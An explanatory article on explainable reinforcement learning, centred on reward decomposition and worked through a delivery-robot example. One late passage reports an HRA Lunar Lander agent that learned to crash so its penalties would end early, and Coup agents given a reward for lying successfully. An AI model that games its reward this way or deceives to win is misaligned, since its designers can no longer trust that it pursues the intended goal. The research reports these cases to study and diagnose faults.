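# Causal, consequence-based, reward-decomposition, hierarchical and relational explanations of reinforcement learning agents

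## What has to be explained when a reinforcement learning agent acts?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Engineers have used it to train programs that play Go, robots that grasp objects and controllers that set traffic lights. A trained agent can do its job very well even when the people who built it cannot say why it chose one action over another. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to explain these choices. It took shape after 2017, when the US defence research agency DARPA launched a programme on explainable artificial intelligence. *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023) reviews 189 studies, most of them from the five years after that launch.

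Many explanation methods for reinforcement learning agents come from earlier work on classifiers, such as image-recognition systems, and show which parts of the input mattered to a decision. Five families of methods start instead from the agent's task: the rewards, the consequences of the agent's actions, the causes in its environment, the subtasks, or the objects and their relations. Most of their founding papers date from 2017 to 2020.

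### States, rewards and Q-values

At each moment the agent is in a state, which describes its situation. A robot's state, for example, could be its position and sensor readings. The agent picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. Researchers usually describe this process as a Markov decision process, meaning that the probability of reaching each next state depends only on the current state and action.

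The agent aims to maximize its total reward over time, which may require a loss on the next step. Most systems discount future rewards by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so that distant rewards count for less. With γ = 1 there is no discounting. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected total future reward, usually discounted, from taking that action and following the agent's policy afterwards. An agent with accurate Q-values can simply choose the action with the highest Q-value.

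Some agents use a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action; the designers may supply it, or the agent may learn it. A model-free agent does without one and learns its Q-values, or its policy, directly from experience. Q-learning is the textbook case. After every step the agent corrects its estimate by a rule that Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives as

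Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s and a are the current state and action, r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

### A robot with two routes

A delivery robot stands at a junction from which two routes lead to its destination. The busy hall takes 4 steps. The robot meets 6 people on the way, and on the last step there is a 10% chance of a collision, which prevents the delivery. The service corridor takes 8 steps, is empty, and carries no risk of collision. The designers have set the reward at 10 for a delivery, −30 for a collision and −0.5 for each step, with no discounting. The two Q-values at the junction are then

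Hall: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 − 4 × 0.5 = 4

Corridor: 10 − 8 × 0.5 = 6

The robot takes the corridor. A user who sees it set off on the longer route asks why it did not take the hall.

"Because 6 is more than 4" is true but doesn't help the user. A Q-value is a sum, and very different prospects can have the same sum. A perfectly safe route of twelve steps would also be worth 4, so nobody can tell from the number whether the problem with the hall is danger or distance. Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *Explainability in reinforcement learning* that once a reinforcement learning system has added up the individual rewards, the positive and negative factors behind a choice are no longer visible.

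The number is also an average, and no single trip through the hall earns 4. Nine trips in ten earn 8, and the tenth earns −32. An agent that maximises expected reward is indifferent between this gamble and a certain 4, though many users would not be. Krajna and colleagues therefore argue that explanations should take account of attitudes to risk, since people often face a decision only once, not the many times needed for their results to approach the average.

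A model-free agent loses the separate motives as it learns. At the last step of the hall, for example, the correct Q-value is 5.5, which is the 9 expected from delivery minus 3 for the collision risk and 0.5 for the step. With α = 0.1, a collision brings a reward of −30.5 and lowers the estimate from 5.5 to 1.9, while a delivery brings 9.5 and raises it from 5.5 to 5.9. Over many trips, nine small rises balance one large fall, and the estimate stays around 5.5. The agent stores no record that collisions occur or that they happen one time in ten.

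The robot's choice also depends on discounting, which the user cannot see. If the designers changed γ from 1 to 0.9 without changing the rewards, the hall would be worth about 2.7 and the corridor about 1.9, so the robot would take the hall. The corridor is safer, but its delivery reward would come too late for the added safety to make up for the discounting. A full explanation of the robot's choice therefore has to cover the rewards, the probability of each outcome, and how much weight the agent gives later rewards.

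This difficulty arises even without neural networks. The robot at the junction needs only a table with two entries, which anyone can inspect, but the table doesn't answer the user's question. Neural networks add another difficulty because nobody can read their thousands or millions of parameters. Designers use them to approximate the Q-values or the policy when there are too many states to list.

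Methods that highlight influential inputs do not fill this gap. Krajna and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that stops. "A pedestrian appeared in front of the car" is a correct answer, and people find it sufficient because they mentally fill in what would have happened otherwise. At the junction, a heat map over the robot's camera image might highlight the crowd in the hall. It would not show whether the crowd matters because it slows the robot, because the robot might hit someone, or because the reward penalises meeting people. The reward has no such penalty. As Bekkemoen points out, decisions in reinforcement learning have short-term and long-term consequences, and a method that explains only the immediate response to an input leaves those out.

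The missing term is a large part of why anyone wants the explanation. Bekkemoen traces the need for explanations to unwanted effects that appear when a system goes into use and that its designers could not, or did not, write into its objective. The hospital or office that runs the robot may care that it disturbs six people on every trip through the hall. The robot's choice happens to suit them, but for an unrelated reason, and the robot would go back to the hall if it became safe while staying crowded.

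### What kind of answer the user wants

The user's question contrasts a fact, which is what the agent did (taking the corridor), with a foil, which is the alternative the user had in mind (taking the hall). *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Puiutta and Veith, 2020), drawing on research in psychology, notes that people tend to answer "why X?" as if the question were "why X and not Y?", even when nobody has mentioned Y, because a complete explanation of X would be too much to take in. The answer depends on the foil. If the foil is the hall, the answer is the risk of a collision. If the user had wondered why the robot did not stay where it was, the answer would be the reward of 10 for a delivery. A foil can be a single action or a whole alternative policy.

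Besides "Why not?", Bekkemoen's list of questions that people ask agents includes how the agent works, what it will do, what it would do if something happened, and how to get it to do something else. The last question has an exact answer for the robot. If p is the chance of a collision, the hall is worth 8 − 40p, which exceeds the corridor's 6 only when p is below 5%. A manager who wants the robot in the hall therefore has to cut the risk to less than half its current level. This answer is more practical than a reason for the original choice, and producing it takes different information.

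Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as the robot's choice at a particular junction, while a global explanation covers the agent's behaviour as a whole. For example, a global explanation might be that the robot will accept a detour of up to eight extra steps to avoid a one-in-ten chance of a collision at the end of a route. The user can then predict the robot's choices at junctions it has not yet reached, but someone who asked about one trip may not want that much information.

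A third difference is where the explanation comes from. A built-in explanation, often called "intrinsic", comes from how the agent was made. The simplest example is a small decision tree that serves as the policy, since anyone can follow its branches to the action. A post hoc explanation comes afterwards, once the agent is finished. Post hoc methods often rely on a surrogate, a simpler model that researchers fit to the agent or its environment and then use to explain the agent. This leaves the original agent and its performance unchanged. However, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) observe in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that the resulting explanation is of the approximation, not the original policy.

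How much that matters depends on faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what determined the agent's choice. Researchers do not use the term consistently. Bekkemoen finds no clear line between "faithfulness" and "fidelity", and several authors measure one or the other by counting how often a surrogate gives the same output as the agent. Such agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a surrogate can match the agent's choices for a different reason. Suppose the robot avoids collisions, and the surrogate consists of the rule "take the route with fewer people". The rule predicts the robot's choice at the junction correctly, and will keep doing so as long as crowds and collisions go together. But if seven people stand in the corridor behind a railing, where the robot cannot touch them, the rule picks the hall while the robot still takes the corridor.

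An unfaithful explanation can do harm because it is plausible. Some systems learn to explain agents from examples in which people describe why an agent might have acted as it did. Milani and colleagues caution that such rationalisations may raise users' trust without being grounded in the agent's decision process.

Faithfulness to the agent also differs from truth about the world. If the hall's real collision risk were 2%, and the robot had been unlucky in training, the hall would be worth 7.2 and the corridor would be the wrong choice. A faithful explanation would then have to convey the robot's mistaken valuation, which an engineer would need to find the fault. Krajna and colleagues similarly argue that an explanation should reflect the limits of the information and computation behind a decision, and not present the choice as the work of an all-knowing planner. This is difficult for a model-free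 agent because the robot has stored no collision probability. An explanation that cites "a 10% risk" must take the figure from somewhere else, and somebody must check that the figure accounts for the Q-value the robot used.

### Five kinds of answer

Each family offers the user at the junction something different:

- Reward decomposition splits the reward into named parts and learns a separate Q-value for each, so the answer is a balance of gains and losses: the corridor costs more steps, and it saves more than that in collisions and failed deliveries.
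- Consequence-based methods simulate what is likely to follow from the fact and from the foil, and answer with events, such as six people met on one route and none on the other.
- Causal methods use a structural causal model, a set of variables with equations that state how each is determined by its direct causes, and answer with a chain that leads from the action to the outcome that matters.
- Hierarchical methods divide the task into named subtasks, and answer with the subgoal that the current action serves, such as reaching the corridor door.
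- Relational methods make the agent work with objects and the relations between them, and answer by pointing to those that bore on the choice, such as a person standing between the robot and its destination.

Some of these answers are compatible, so a system can offer more than one. In 2023, for example, Rietz and colleagues combined a hierarchical agent with reward decomposition to explain both the overall policy and single actions.

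### How surveys have sorted the methods

Puiutta and Veith wrote what Bekkemoen believes to be the first survey of the field. They took their categories from general explainable AI, classifying methods as global or local and as intrinsic or post hoc. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2020), published the same year, has one main division, between transparent algorithms and post hoc explanation. Krajna and colleagues also distinguished reactive explanations, which concern only the immediate moment, from proactive ones, which refer to the anticipated future. Saulières's survey sorts more than 250 papers first by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of actions or a single action. The four schemes classify the best-known papers of each family as follows.

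| Family | Puiutta and Veith | Heuillet and colleagues | Krajna and colleagues | Saulières |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward decomposition | post hoc, global | transparent | reactive | single action |
| Expected consequences | post hoc, global and local | not classified | proactive | sequence |
| Causal model | post hoc, local | transparent | proactive | single action |
| Hierarchical policy | intrinsic, local | transparent | proactive | whole policy |
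| Relational learning | not classified | transparent | proactive | whole policy |

Some of the disagreement is substantial. Puiutta and Veith classify reward decomposition as post hoc and Heuillet and colleagues classify it as transparent, although both pairs of labels are meant to record when the explanation comes about. Both classifications have some basis. The designers must split the reward before training starts, but the resulting network is no easier to read than any other, and the user sees only charts drawn from its outputs. Bekkemoen adds a middle category for such cases. The three categories are agents that people can read directly, agents that designers have modified before training so that they yield explanations, and post hoc methods, which leave the agent unchanged. For anyone with a finished agent, the important distinction is between post hoc methods and the rest, because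 only post hoc methods apply without retraining. Reward decomposition in its original form requires retraining, so it counts as built-in.

The label "reactive" is also questionable for reward decomposition. Each part of a decomposed Q-value is still a sum over the whole future, so the robot's collision score at the junction already includes a danger four steps away. However, the score does not show when or how the collision would happen, which gives Krajna and colleagues a narrower reason to separate this family from the other four.

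Other schemes cut across these families. Milani and colleagues group methods by the part of the agent that they explain: the immediate context of an action, the learning process and the decision problem, or long-term behaviour. This puts causal models and reward decomposition under one heading, along with a hierarchical method for robot manipulation, which is included because it displays a Q-value for each subtask. Saulières states that researchers have reached no consensus on a taxonomy, and that hierarchical and relational learning began as ways to improve performance and generalisation and were later used for explanation. Their place in any scheme of explanation methods therefore depends partly on how people have chosen to use them.

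Saulières counts 176 works that explain policies, 90 that explain single actions, and 13 that explain sequences. The user at the junction, who wants two whole routes compared, is asking for an explanation of sequences, the least studied of the three.

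## Which part of the reward decided the choice?

The robot's Q-values of 6 for the corridor and 4 for the hall don't show the trade-off between the routes, because the designers add up the rewards before the robot learns from them. Reward decomposition delays this addition until the robot chooses an action.

Researchers first split rewards to make learning faster. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) cites examples by Russell and Zimdars in 2003 and by van Seijen and colleagues in 2017. More recently, Terzolo and Sinha's *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) splits the reward of language-model agents by subtask, so that each stage of a long task gets its own credit during training. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues asked what a person could learn about a choice from the separate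 Q-values. Later work on explanation usually starts from their version.

### One Q-value for each part

In an ordinary task the reward R(s, a) is a single number. In a decomposed task it is a vector, a list with one number R_c(s, a) for each named part c, and the ordinary reward is the sum of the list. The Q-value of any fixed policy π then splits in the same way:

Q^π(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c^π(s, a)

Here Q_c^π(s, a) is the Q-value that counts only rewards of type c. Every term uses the same policy π. The agent's objective is still the total reward, so the split doesn't change the task.

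Many rewards already have such parts. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention a program that plays the video game Dota 2, whose reward adds up more than ten quantities, such as kills, deaths and net worth. The delivery robot's reward has three parts, which are delivery, collision and energy (the penalty for each step).

| Route | Delivery | Collision | Energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 10 | 0 | −4 | 6 |
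| Hall | 9 | −3 | −2 | 4 |
| Corridor minus hall | +1 | +3 | −2 | +2 |

The bottom row shows the answer to the user's question. The corridor scores 2 lower on energy, but gains 3 from avoided collisions and 1 from deliveries that would otherwise fail. The +3 and the +1 both come from avoiding the same possible crash, in which the robot would receive a penalty and also lose a delivery. The parts follow how the designers wrote the reward, so one event can affect several of them.

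### Three ways to learn the parts

An agent can learn each part with the Q-learning rule, applied to one part of the reward at a time:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α [r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′) − Q_c(s, a)]

The difficulty is which next action a′ to use. Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three answers:

- Decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ) uses the action with the highest total Q-value in s′, and uses it for every part.
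- The Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), the 2017 method of van Seijen and colleagues, uses a different action for each part, namely the one that is best for that part alone.
- Decomposed reward SARSA (drSARSA), which goes back to Russell and Zimdars, uses the action that the agent really takes next during training, including the random actions it takes in order to explore.

At the junction, all three rules give the same values, because the robot has no choices left once it has entered a route. They differ one step earlier, when the robot still has to choose a route. The table shows the values each rule would produce there for moving to the junction, which takes one more step. The drSARSA values are for a robot that picks a route at random one time in ten, and so enters the hall on 5% of its training trips.

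| Rule | Delivery | Collision | Energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drQ | 10 | 0 | −4.5 | 5.5 |
| HRA | 10 | 0 | −2.5 | 7.5 |
| drSARSA | 9.95 | −0.15 | −4.4 | 5.4 |

No route is worth 7.5, because HRA adds the delivery and collision values from the corridor to the energy value from the hall, and the robot cannot take both. A total computed this way can be too high but never too low, because adding the best value for each part gives at least as much as the best total for any single route.

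The error can also change what the agent does. Suppose the robot could take a goods lift here, which delivers without risk in seven steps and is therefore worth 6.5. An HRA robot would pass up the lift because it values the corridor at 7.5, and would then earn only 5.5 there. Juozapaitis and colleagues note that an HRA agent can perform arbitrarily badly even with unlimited training. Even when it performs well, its parts don't describe the policy it follows, so they are a poor basis for an explanation.

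The fault in drSARSA is milder. The algorithm learns values for a single policy, but that policy is the one used in training, which includes random actions. People usually turn exploration off when they deploy an agent, so the chart for the deployed robot would show a small collision risk on a path where it never enters the hall. Reducing exploration during training doesn't solve the problem, because an explanation also needs accurate values for the actions the agent rejects, and the agent has to try those actions to learn their values.

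For drQ, Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that the total converges to the Q-value of the optimal policy and that each part converges to its correct value under the same policy. Explanations need the second result, which the usual proof for Q-learning does not cover. That proof relies on every update shrinking the distance to the correct value. Early in training, a drQ update to one part may not do this, because the next action used in the update depends on all the other parts, which are still changing. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that the updates do shrink the distance after a finite number of them.

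The theorem applies when the agent stores its values in a table, updates every combination of state and action infinitely often, and lowers its learning rate at a suitable pace (the rates must add up to infinity and their squares to a finite number). An exact tie between routes can also affect the parts. If the corridor took twelve steps, both routes would be worth 4, and the parts one step before the junction would depend on which route the robot settled on.

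The guarantee does not cover neural networks. Juozapaitis and colleagues extend drQ to them with drDQN, which gives each part of the reward its own network or its own set of outputs on a shared one. Sharing a network saves computing resources, but Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025) found in *Strategy Masking* that the more finely they split a reward, the larger the network had to be.

HRA was still used after this criticism. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) bases its explanations on HRA, after a check in a driving simulation that it learned about as well as an agent with an undivided reward. This check measured the agent's performance, so it leaves open whether the parts on the chart are those of the policy that produced that performance.

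### Two formats for the answer

Juozapaitis and colleagues turn the learned parts into two kinds of explanation, both of which compare a pair of actions. The reward difference explanation, or RDX, is the list of differences between the parts:

Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

Positive entries are reasons for preferring a₁, and negative entries are reasons against it. The robot's RDX is the bottom row of the first table (+1, +3, −2). An RDX is usually drawn as a bar chart with one bar for each part of the reward.

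A chart with ten or more parts becomes hard to read, so the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) picks out the bars that matter. It consists of two sets, both drawn from the positive and negative reasons in the chart. The sizes of the negative reasons add up to d, the total disadvantage of the chosen action. The first set, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of positive reasons whose sum exceeds d. A program can find it by adding positive reasons, starting with the largest, until their sum exceeds d.

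For the robot, d is 2. The collision part is worth 3, which outweighs the disadvantage by itself, so MSX⁺ contains only "collision". The robot would take the corridor even if the two routes were equally likely to end in a delivery.

The negative set, MSX⁻, shows why every reason in MSX⁺ is needed. It is the smallest set of negative reasons whose combined size exceeds v, the sum of the reasons in MSX⁺ without the smallest one. The robot has only one reason in MSX⁺, so v is 0, and the energy penalty of 2 exceeds it. The complete answer is "to avoid a collision, despite the extra energy".

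If the corridor were longer, at eleven steps, it would be worth 4.5, still more than the hall, but the energy difference would be −3.5. Collision alone no longer outweighs that, so MSX⁺ also needs delivery (3 + 1 = 4). Without delivery the advantage is only 3, which is less than the energy disadvantage of 3.5, so the explanation includes energy too. It then contains every bar on the chart and is no shorter than the chart itself.

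Khan and colleagues had proposed a similar idea in 2009, with a stricter test. They assumed the worst possible value for every reason left out of the explanation, which produces longer explanations. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead use the agent's predicted values, on the grounds that its preference is based on them. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), a survey, still presents both formats as the standard ways to compare actions under reward decomposition.

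### Cliffworld and Lunar Lander

The charts' accuracy is hard to check in a large task because nobody knows the true values. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore began with Cliffworld, a grid small enough to compute every part of the values exactly. Its cells can hold cliffs, a monster, gold bars and treasure, and the reward has one part for each. The best policy goes around a range of cliffs to a treasure worth 15.

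The experiment trained a drDQN agent, a neural version of drSARSA and an HRA agent, and compared the value parts each had learned with the exact ones for the policy it was following at the time. The first two agents learned the best policy, and their error fell almost to zero. The HRA agent failed at the task and its error stayed large, which is clear evidence against HRA. The argument against drSARSA is mostly theoretical and finds little support here, since drSARSA's charts looked much the same as drDQN's.

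The charts also showed why the HRA agent failed. In the cell directly below the treasure, it kept moving right into a wall instead of moving up, which would have ended the episode with the treasure. After any other move, the agent could still collect gold, so HRA's gold part included gold in the value of those moves, and its treasure part included the treasure too. Those moves therefore had a higher total value than moving up, and the agent stayed in place without collecting either reward.

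Lunar Lander is a simulation in which the agent fires a rocket's engines to land it. The agent gains 100 points for a safe landing, loses 100 for a crash, and loses points for using fuel. It also receives several shaping rewards, which are small extra rewards that designers add to guide learning. These depend on the rocket's angle, its speed, its distance from the landing pad and whether its legs touch the ground. The drDQN and drSARSA agents learned to land safely, while the HRA agent got steadily worse.

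The first of three findings from the charts was that shaping rewards almost entirely determined the choices of the two successful agents. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the danger of a crash to matter most close to the landing pad. Even there, the minimal sufficient explanation consisted of speed and distance from the pad. They regard this as a warning, because designers ultimately care about the landing, not the shaping rewards.

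A small landing bar can also have a harmless explanation, however. An RDX compares two actions for a single step and assumes that the agent follows its usual policy afterwards. If a good agent can recover from one idle step, both actions lead to a safe landing almost every time, so the difference in the landing part is close to zero however much the landing is worth. The shaping rewards change at every step, so their differences remain. A small bar means that this choice hardly affects that part of the reward, but that part may still have had a large influence on the policy as a whole.

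The second finding is that the HRA agent preferred to crash. Its chart from shortly before a crash showed that it favoured doing nothing over firing the main engine because doing nothing avoided penalties for fuel, speed and instability. Crashing stopped these penalties by ending the episode early, and the Q-values for each of them had been learned without regard to the penalty for crashing.

The third concerns the training software. Some parts of the reward can only be negative, such as the penalty for speed, yet the HRA agent gave them huge positive Q-values. This was traced to Adam, a widely used optimiser that adapts the size of each change to the network's weights. Early in training, Adam could push these values slightly above zero. Later updates then used the wrong values as targets, and the error grew. It would have been hard to notice from the total Q-value alone, because a positive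 total is normal.

In these case studies, the researchers examined trained agents through their own interface and described what they noticed. Their stated aim was to show that the interface is useful to experts in reinforcement learning, and they ran a separate study with non-experts at the same time. The case studies are good evidence that decomposition can expose faults to someone who knows what a Q-value should look like, though they cover only a few faults in two small simulations.

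Later applications have also been for engineers. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Flight Control through Reward Decomposition*, Lemos (2022) chose drDQN to control a simulated Cessna Citation 500 business jet, arguing that pilots and certification bodies must be able to follow how an aircraft's automation reaches its decisions. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (Iturria-Rivera, Gaigalas and colleagues, 2024) applied decomposition to a team of agents that adjust the data rate of virtual-reality traffic on a wireless network. The agents' reward combined delay, data rate and the share of packets delivered. The decomposition showed that packet delivery contributed most to good performance, which is useful when designing such a reward.

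### When the reward has no named parts

Many tasks give a single reward for success, which leaves nothing to split. One remedy is to write a new reward that has parts. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) does this for a simulated robot arm that should pick coloured cubes from a table and leave the bowls alone. One part of the reward depends on the shape of the object picked up, and the other on its colour. For each part, the agent learns a Q-value for every pixel of the camera image, and the arm reaches for the pixel where the two Q-values have the highest sum. The update uses the same next action for both parts, as drQ does.

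Each action here is a complete grasp at a chosen point. Lu and colleagues avoided smaller movements because they are ambiguous. If several objects lie to the left of the gripper, an explanation of "move left" doesn't show which one the robot is reaching for. Splitting the reward did not harm performance. The arm chose correctly 90.93% of the time, compared with 87.64% for ordinary Q-learning on the summed reward.

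Each value is named after the reward it predicts, but a reader can easily mistake that name for the feature that caused the value. In one of their examples, the robot chose a blue cube (colour value 0.557, shape value 0.516) over a red cube (colour 0.017, shape 0.745). The difference is +0.54 for colour and −0.23 for shape, so the robot chose the blue cube for its colour, which ranked higher in the task. But both objects are cubes, so their shapes cannot account for the difference in shape values. That difference may reflect how likely each grasp was to succeed, or what the arm could pick up afterwards.

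A program can also try to find the parts of the reward by itself. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model rewrites the reward function's code as named parts. *RD2* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tackles the harder case in which the agent sees only the total reward.

The obstacle is that a total reward can be split in infinitely many ways. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid called Monster-Treasure, where the agent earns 2 for reaching a treasure and loses 2 for bumping into a monster. A program could split the reward equally between two parts or put all of it in one. It could also add any amount to one part and subtract the same amount from the other. All these splits add up to the original reward and lead to the same behaviour.

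Different splits of the same total reward can lead to different explanations. Suppose the robot's energy part subtracted 1 for each step instead of 0.5, and its delivery part added 0.5 for each step. The totals would not change, so the robot would still take the corridor. But corridor minus hall would be delivery +3, collision +3, energy −4. Collision alone would no longer outweigh the energy disadvantage, so the minimal sufficient explanation would have to include delivery. An explanation of this kind always depends on how the reward is split, and the agent's behaviour cannot show which split is right.

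RD2 favours splits in which each part of the reward can be predicted from as little of the state as possible, and it requires each part to use some information that the others don't. In Monster-Treasure, this favours splitting the reward into a treasure part and a monster part, because the first depends only on the positions of the agent and the treasure, and the second only on those of the agent and the monster. For each part, RD2 learns a mask that hides the rest of the state and a network that predicts the part from what remains.

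RD2 worked well on this grid. When the agent reached the treasure and hit the monster at the same moment, the total reward was 0, but RD2 still predicted 1.92 for one part and −1.84 for the other. The separation was less clean on Atari games. In *Gopher*, the player defends carrots and earns 0.8 for hitting a gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole. In one example, RD2 divided a reward of 0.8 into 0.61 and 0.21, so about a quarter of it went to the wrong part. Lin and colleagues wanted to speed up learning, and they did so on the games they chose. Using RD2 for explanation also requires someone to choose the number of parts and then work out from pictures what each one stands for.

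*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) adapts this approach to explanation. The paper criticizes ordinary reward decomposition because a long bar for "collision" doesn't show what in the robot's surroundings made it long. Its method also learns a mask for each part of the reward. The portion of the state that a mask leaves visible must be small and enough to predict that part of the reward, and it should overlap as little as possible with the portions used for other parts. The user sees the masks beside the Q-value bars. In *Gopher*, one mask follows the gopher and another follows the ground. The researchers checked these matches by hand after training.

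The masks were tested by measuring how often the agent would make the same decision from the masked state as from the full one. In *Gopher* the two decisions agreed in about 85% of cases. In *MsPacman* they agreed in only 66%, compared with 88% for a version that didn't require the masks to be small and overlap little. In that game, these requirements made the masks easier to read but a worse account of the agent's decisions. The paper identifies rewards that depend on one another as a difficulty. Eating an energy pill, for example, earns points and also lets the agent eat ghosts for more points. The delivery and collision parts of the robot's reward are linked in a similar way, since a crash affects both.

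### When the agent is already trained

All these methods change how the agent learns. An operator may be unable or unwilling to retrain a finished agent, and some agents never learn Q-values. But Q^π = Σ_c Q_c^π holds for any fixed policy, however it was produced, so anyone who can run the policy and record each part of the reward can estimate each Q_c^π afterwards.

*CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) does this for programs that manage computer networks. One of its two examples is a controller that picks the picture quality for each few seconds of streamed video. The controller's reward has three parts: picture quality, changes in quality, and stalling. The main uncertainty is the state of the network, which nobody can model well, so *CrystalBox* runs the finished controller on recorded network conditions. It adds up each part of the reward from every moment onwards and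 trains a separate neural network to predict these sums from the state and the action. Some runs begin with an action the controller would not have chosen and then follow its policy, so that the predictor also learns about foils.

In CrystalBox's leading example, the controller chose medium quality at one moment and high quality at another, although recent conditions were almost the same. LIME, a popular method that ranks the inputs behind a decision, identified the same inputs in both cases. CrystalBox predicted that high quality would cause heavy stalling in the first case and none in the second. On recordings held out for testing, its predictions had smaller errors than those of two methods that estimate the parts of the reward by sampling past recordings, both for the actions the controller took and for the alternatives. CrystalBox took less than 10 milliseconds to produce an answer,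 while sampling took 50 to 250.

Patel and colleagues tried training the controller and the predictor together on their second example, a program that sets how fast a computer sends data. When they gave the predictor more weight, the controller got worse and the predictor did not improve. They think this was probably because the predictor's correct answers changed every time the policy changed.

The method needs a simulator that can replay recorded conditions and a reward that is informative at every step. The delivery robot's reward doesn't meet the second requirement well, because the collision penalty is large and rare. Even after a hundred simulated trips, the estimate of the collision part, whose true value is −3, would have a standard error of 0.9.

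Like the original charts, the predicted sums don't show when rewards are expected, as *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) also points out. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) splits the value of a given policy by time step as well as by part. For the hall, the collision part of −3 would become 0, 0, 0, −3, which places all the danger at the fourth step. For an event such as a collision, the method can instead show its probability at each step.

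The method learns from experience, without a transition model. It estimates the total reward expected over one step, two steps, three steps and so on, then subtracts consecutive totals to get the reward expected at each step. The experience can come from a different policy, so the method can cover actions that the explained policy never takes.

Ruggeri and colleagues tested it on a simulated taxi with limited fuel and random traffic delays. With 10 units of fuel, the explanation showed a pickup after four or five steps and a drop-off after nine or ten. With 9 units, it showed the taxi refuelling first. The simulation was small enough to compute the exact probabilities, and the average squared error was below 0.001 for every event. Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the explanations are reliable. That holds on average, but the largest errors were much worse, especially for foils, the actions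 that the taxi would not have chosen. For foils, the largest error in probability was 0.44 for a drop-off and 0.78 for a move, so a user who asks why the taxi didn't take an unusual action may get a very inaccurate answer.

### The value of a policy and the reason for its choice

A drQ agent picks the action whose parts have the highest sum, so the bars on the chart add up to the numbers that decided the choice. CrystalBox, which is applied afterwards, predicts the reward the policy will actually earn, and the policy may not have based its choice on that reward.

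A chart of the agent's own values differs from an estimate based on accurate simulations when the agent is mistaken. In the earlier example, the robot's values reflect a 10% collision risk when the real risk is 2%. A chart of those values shows +1 for delivery, +3 for collision and −2 for energy, which correctly explains why the robot took the corridor. Accurate simulations would give +0.2, +0.6 and −2, a total of −1.2, so the corridor is the worse route. This second chart is accurate about the building but doesn't explain the robot's choice. An engineer would want both charts, because the gap between the collision bars shows where the robot's values are wrong.

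The word "fidelity" can obscure this difference. Patel and colleagues use it for the match between their predictions and the rewards the controller later collects. The work on causal state distillation uses it for the agreement between two decisions. If a controller is badly trained, a predictor could score perfectly on the first measure and still list good reasons for the action the controller rejected.

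Many agents do not choose actions by comparing Q-values, so there are no deciding Q-values to display. In an actor-critic agent, one network (the actor) picks the actions, and another (the critic) estimates their value and is used to train the actor. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) shows how to split the critic's estimates into parts for a broad class of these agents, to help designers. The parts describe the signal that trained the actor, but the actor picks actions without the critic and may not have learned everything the critic's values imply.

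Even with drQ, the agent's choice depends only on the sum of the parts. If the network overestimates one part and underestimates another by the same amount, the agent still behaves correctly but the chart is wrong, so good performance doesn't prove that the bars are accurate.

One can test whether a part of the reward affects the choice by changing that part's weight in the sum. If the collision part had a weight of zero, the robot would value the corridor at 6 and the hall at 7, and would take the hall. The choice changes once the collision weight falls below one third, or once the energy weight rises above 2.

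Keane and colleagues applied reward decomposition to agents that play Coup, a card game in which players may lie about their cards. They split the reward into parts for winning, lying successfully, catching other players' lies and provoking mistaken challenges. One agent learned a separate Q-value for each part but, during training, chose its actions using only the Q-value for winning. They then changed the weight on the lying part without further training and ran 5,000 games at each setting. With a weight of 1, up to 70% of the agent's actions were lies, and it won less often. With negative weights, it almost stopped lying and won nearly as often as before.

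The lying part was clearly connected to lying, but the test doesn't show that its values were accurate. The paper's convergence proof covers only the weighted sum that the agent trains on, not the parts with a weight of zero. The stored values are also based on how the agent would act under the old weights. One step before the junction, a robot that had just stopped counting collisions would still value its position at 5.5, based on taking the corridor. It would then turn into the hall, which makes that position worth 6.5 under the new weights.

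## What does the agent expect to happen next?

The robot's reward chart shows that the hall scores 3 points lower on collisions. Many users would find it easier to follow a description of events, such as the robot passing six people in the hall and perhaps hitting one. Consequence-based methods produce such descriptions. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) presents an early one. The method simulates the agent's policy and the alternative that the user had in mind, and reports how the two futures differ.

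### Naming states and outcomes

The simulation needs a transition model, which the designers can train alongside the agent if they don't already have one. The simulated states are of little use to most people because they are lists of numbers, such as coordinates. Van der Waa and colleagues therefore add two translations. The first uses classifiers to turn a state into named concepts, such as "next to a wall". The second takes these concepts and an action and gives the probability of named outcomes, such as "at the goal" or "in a trap", each of which the designers can mark as good or bad. The agent uses neither translation when it learns or acts, so they don't change its behaviour.

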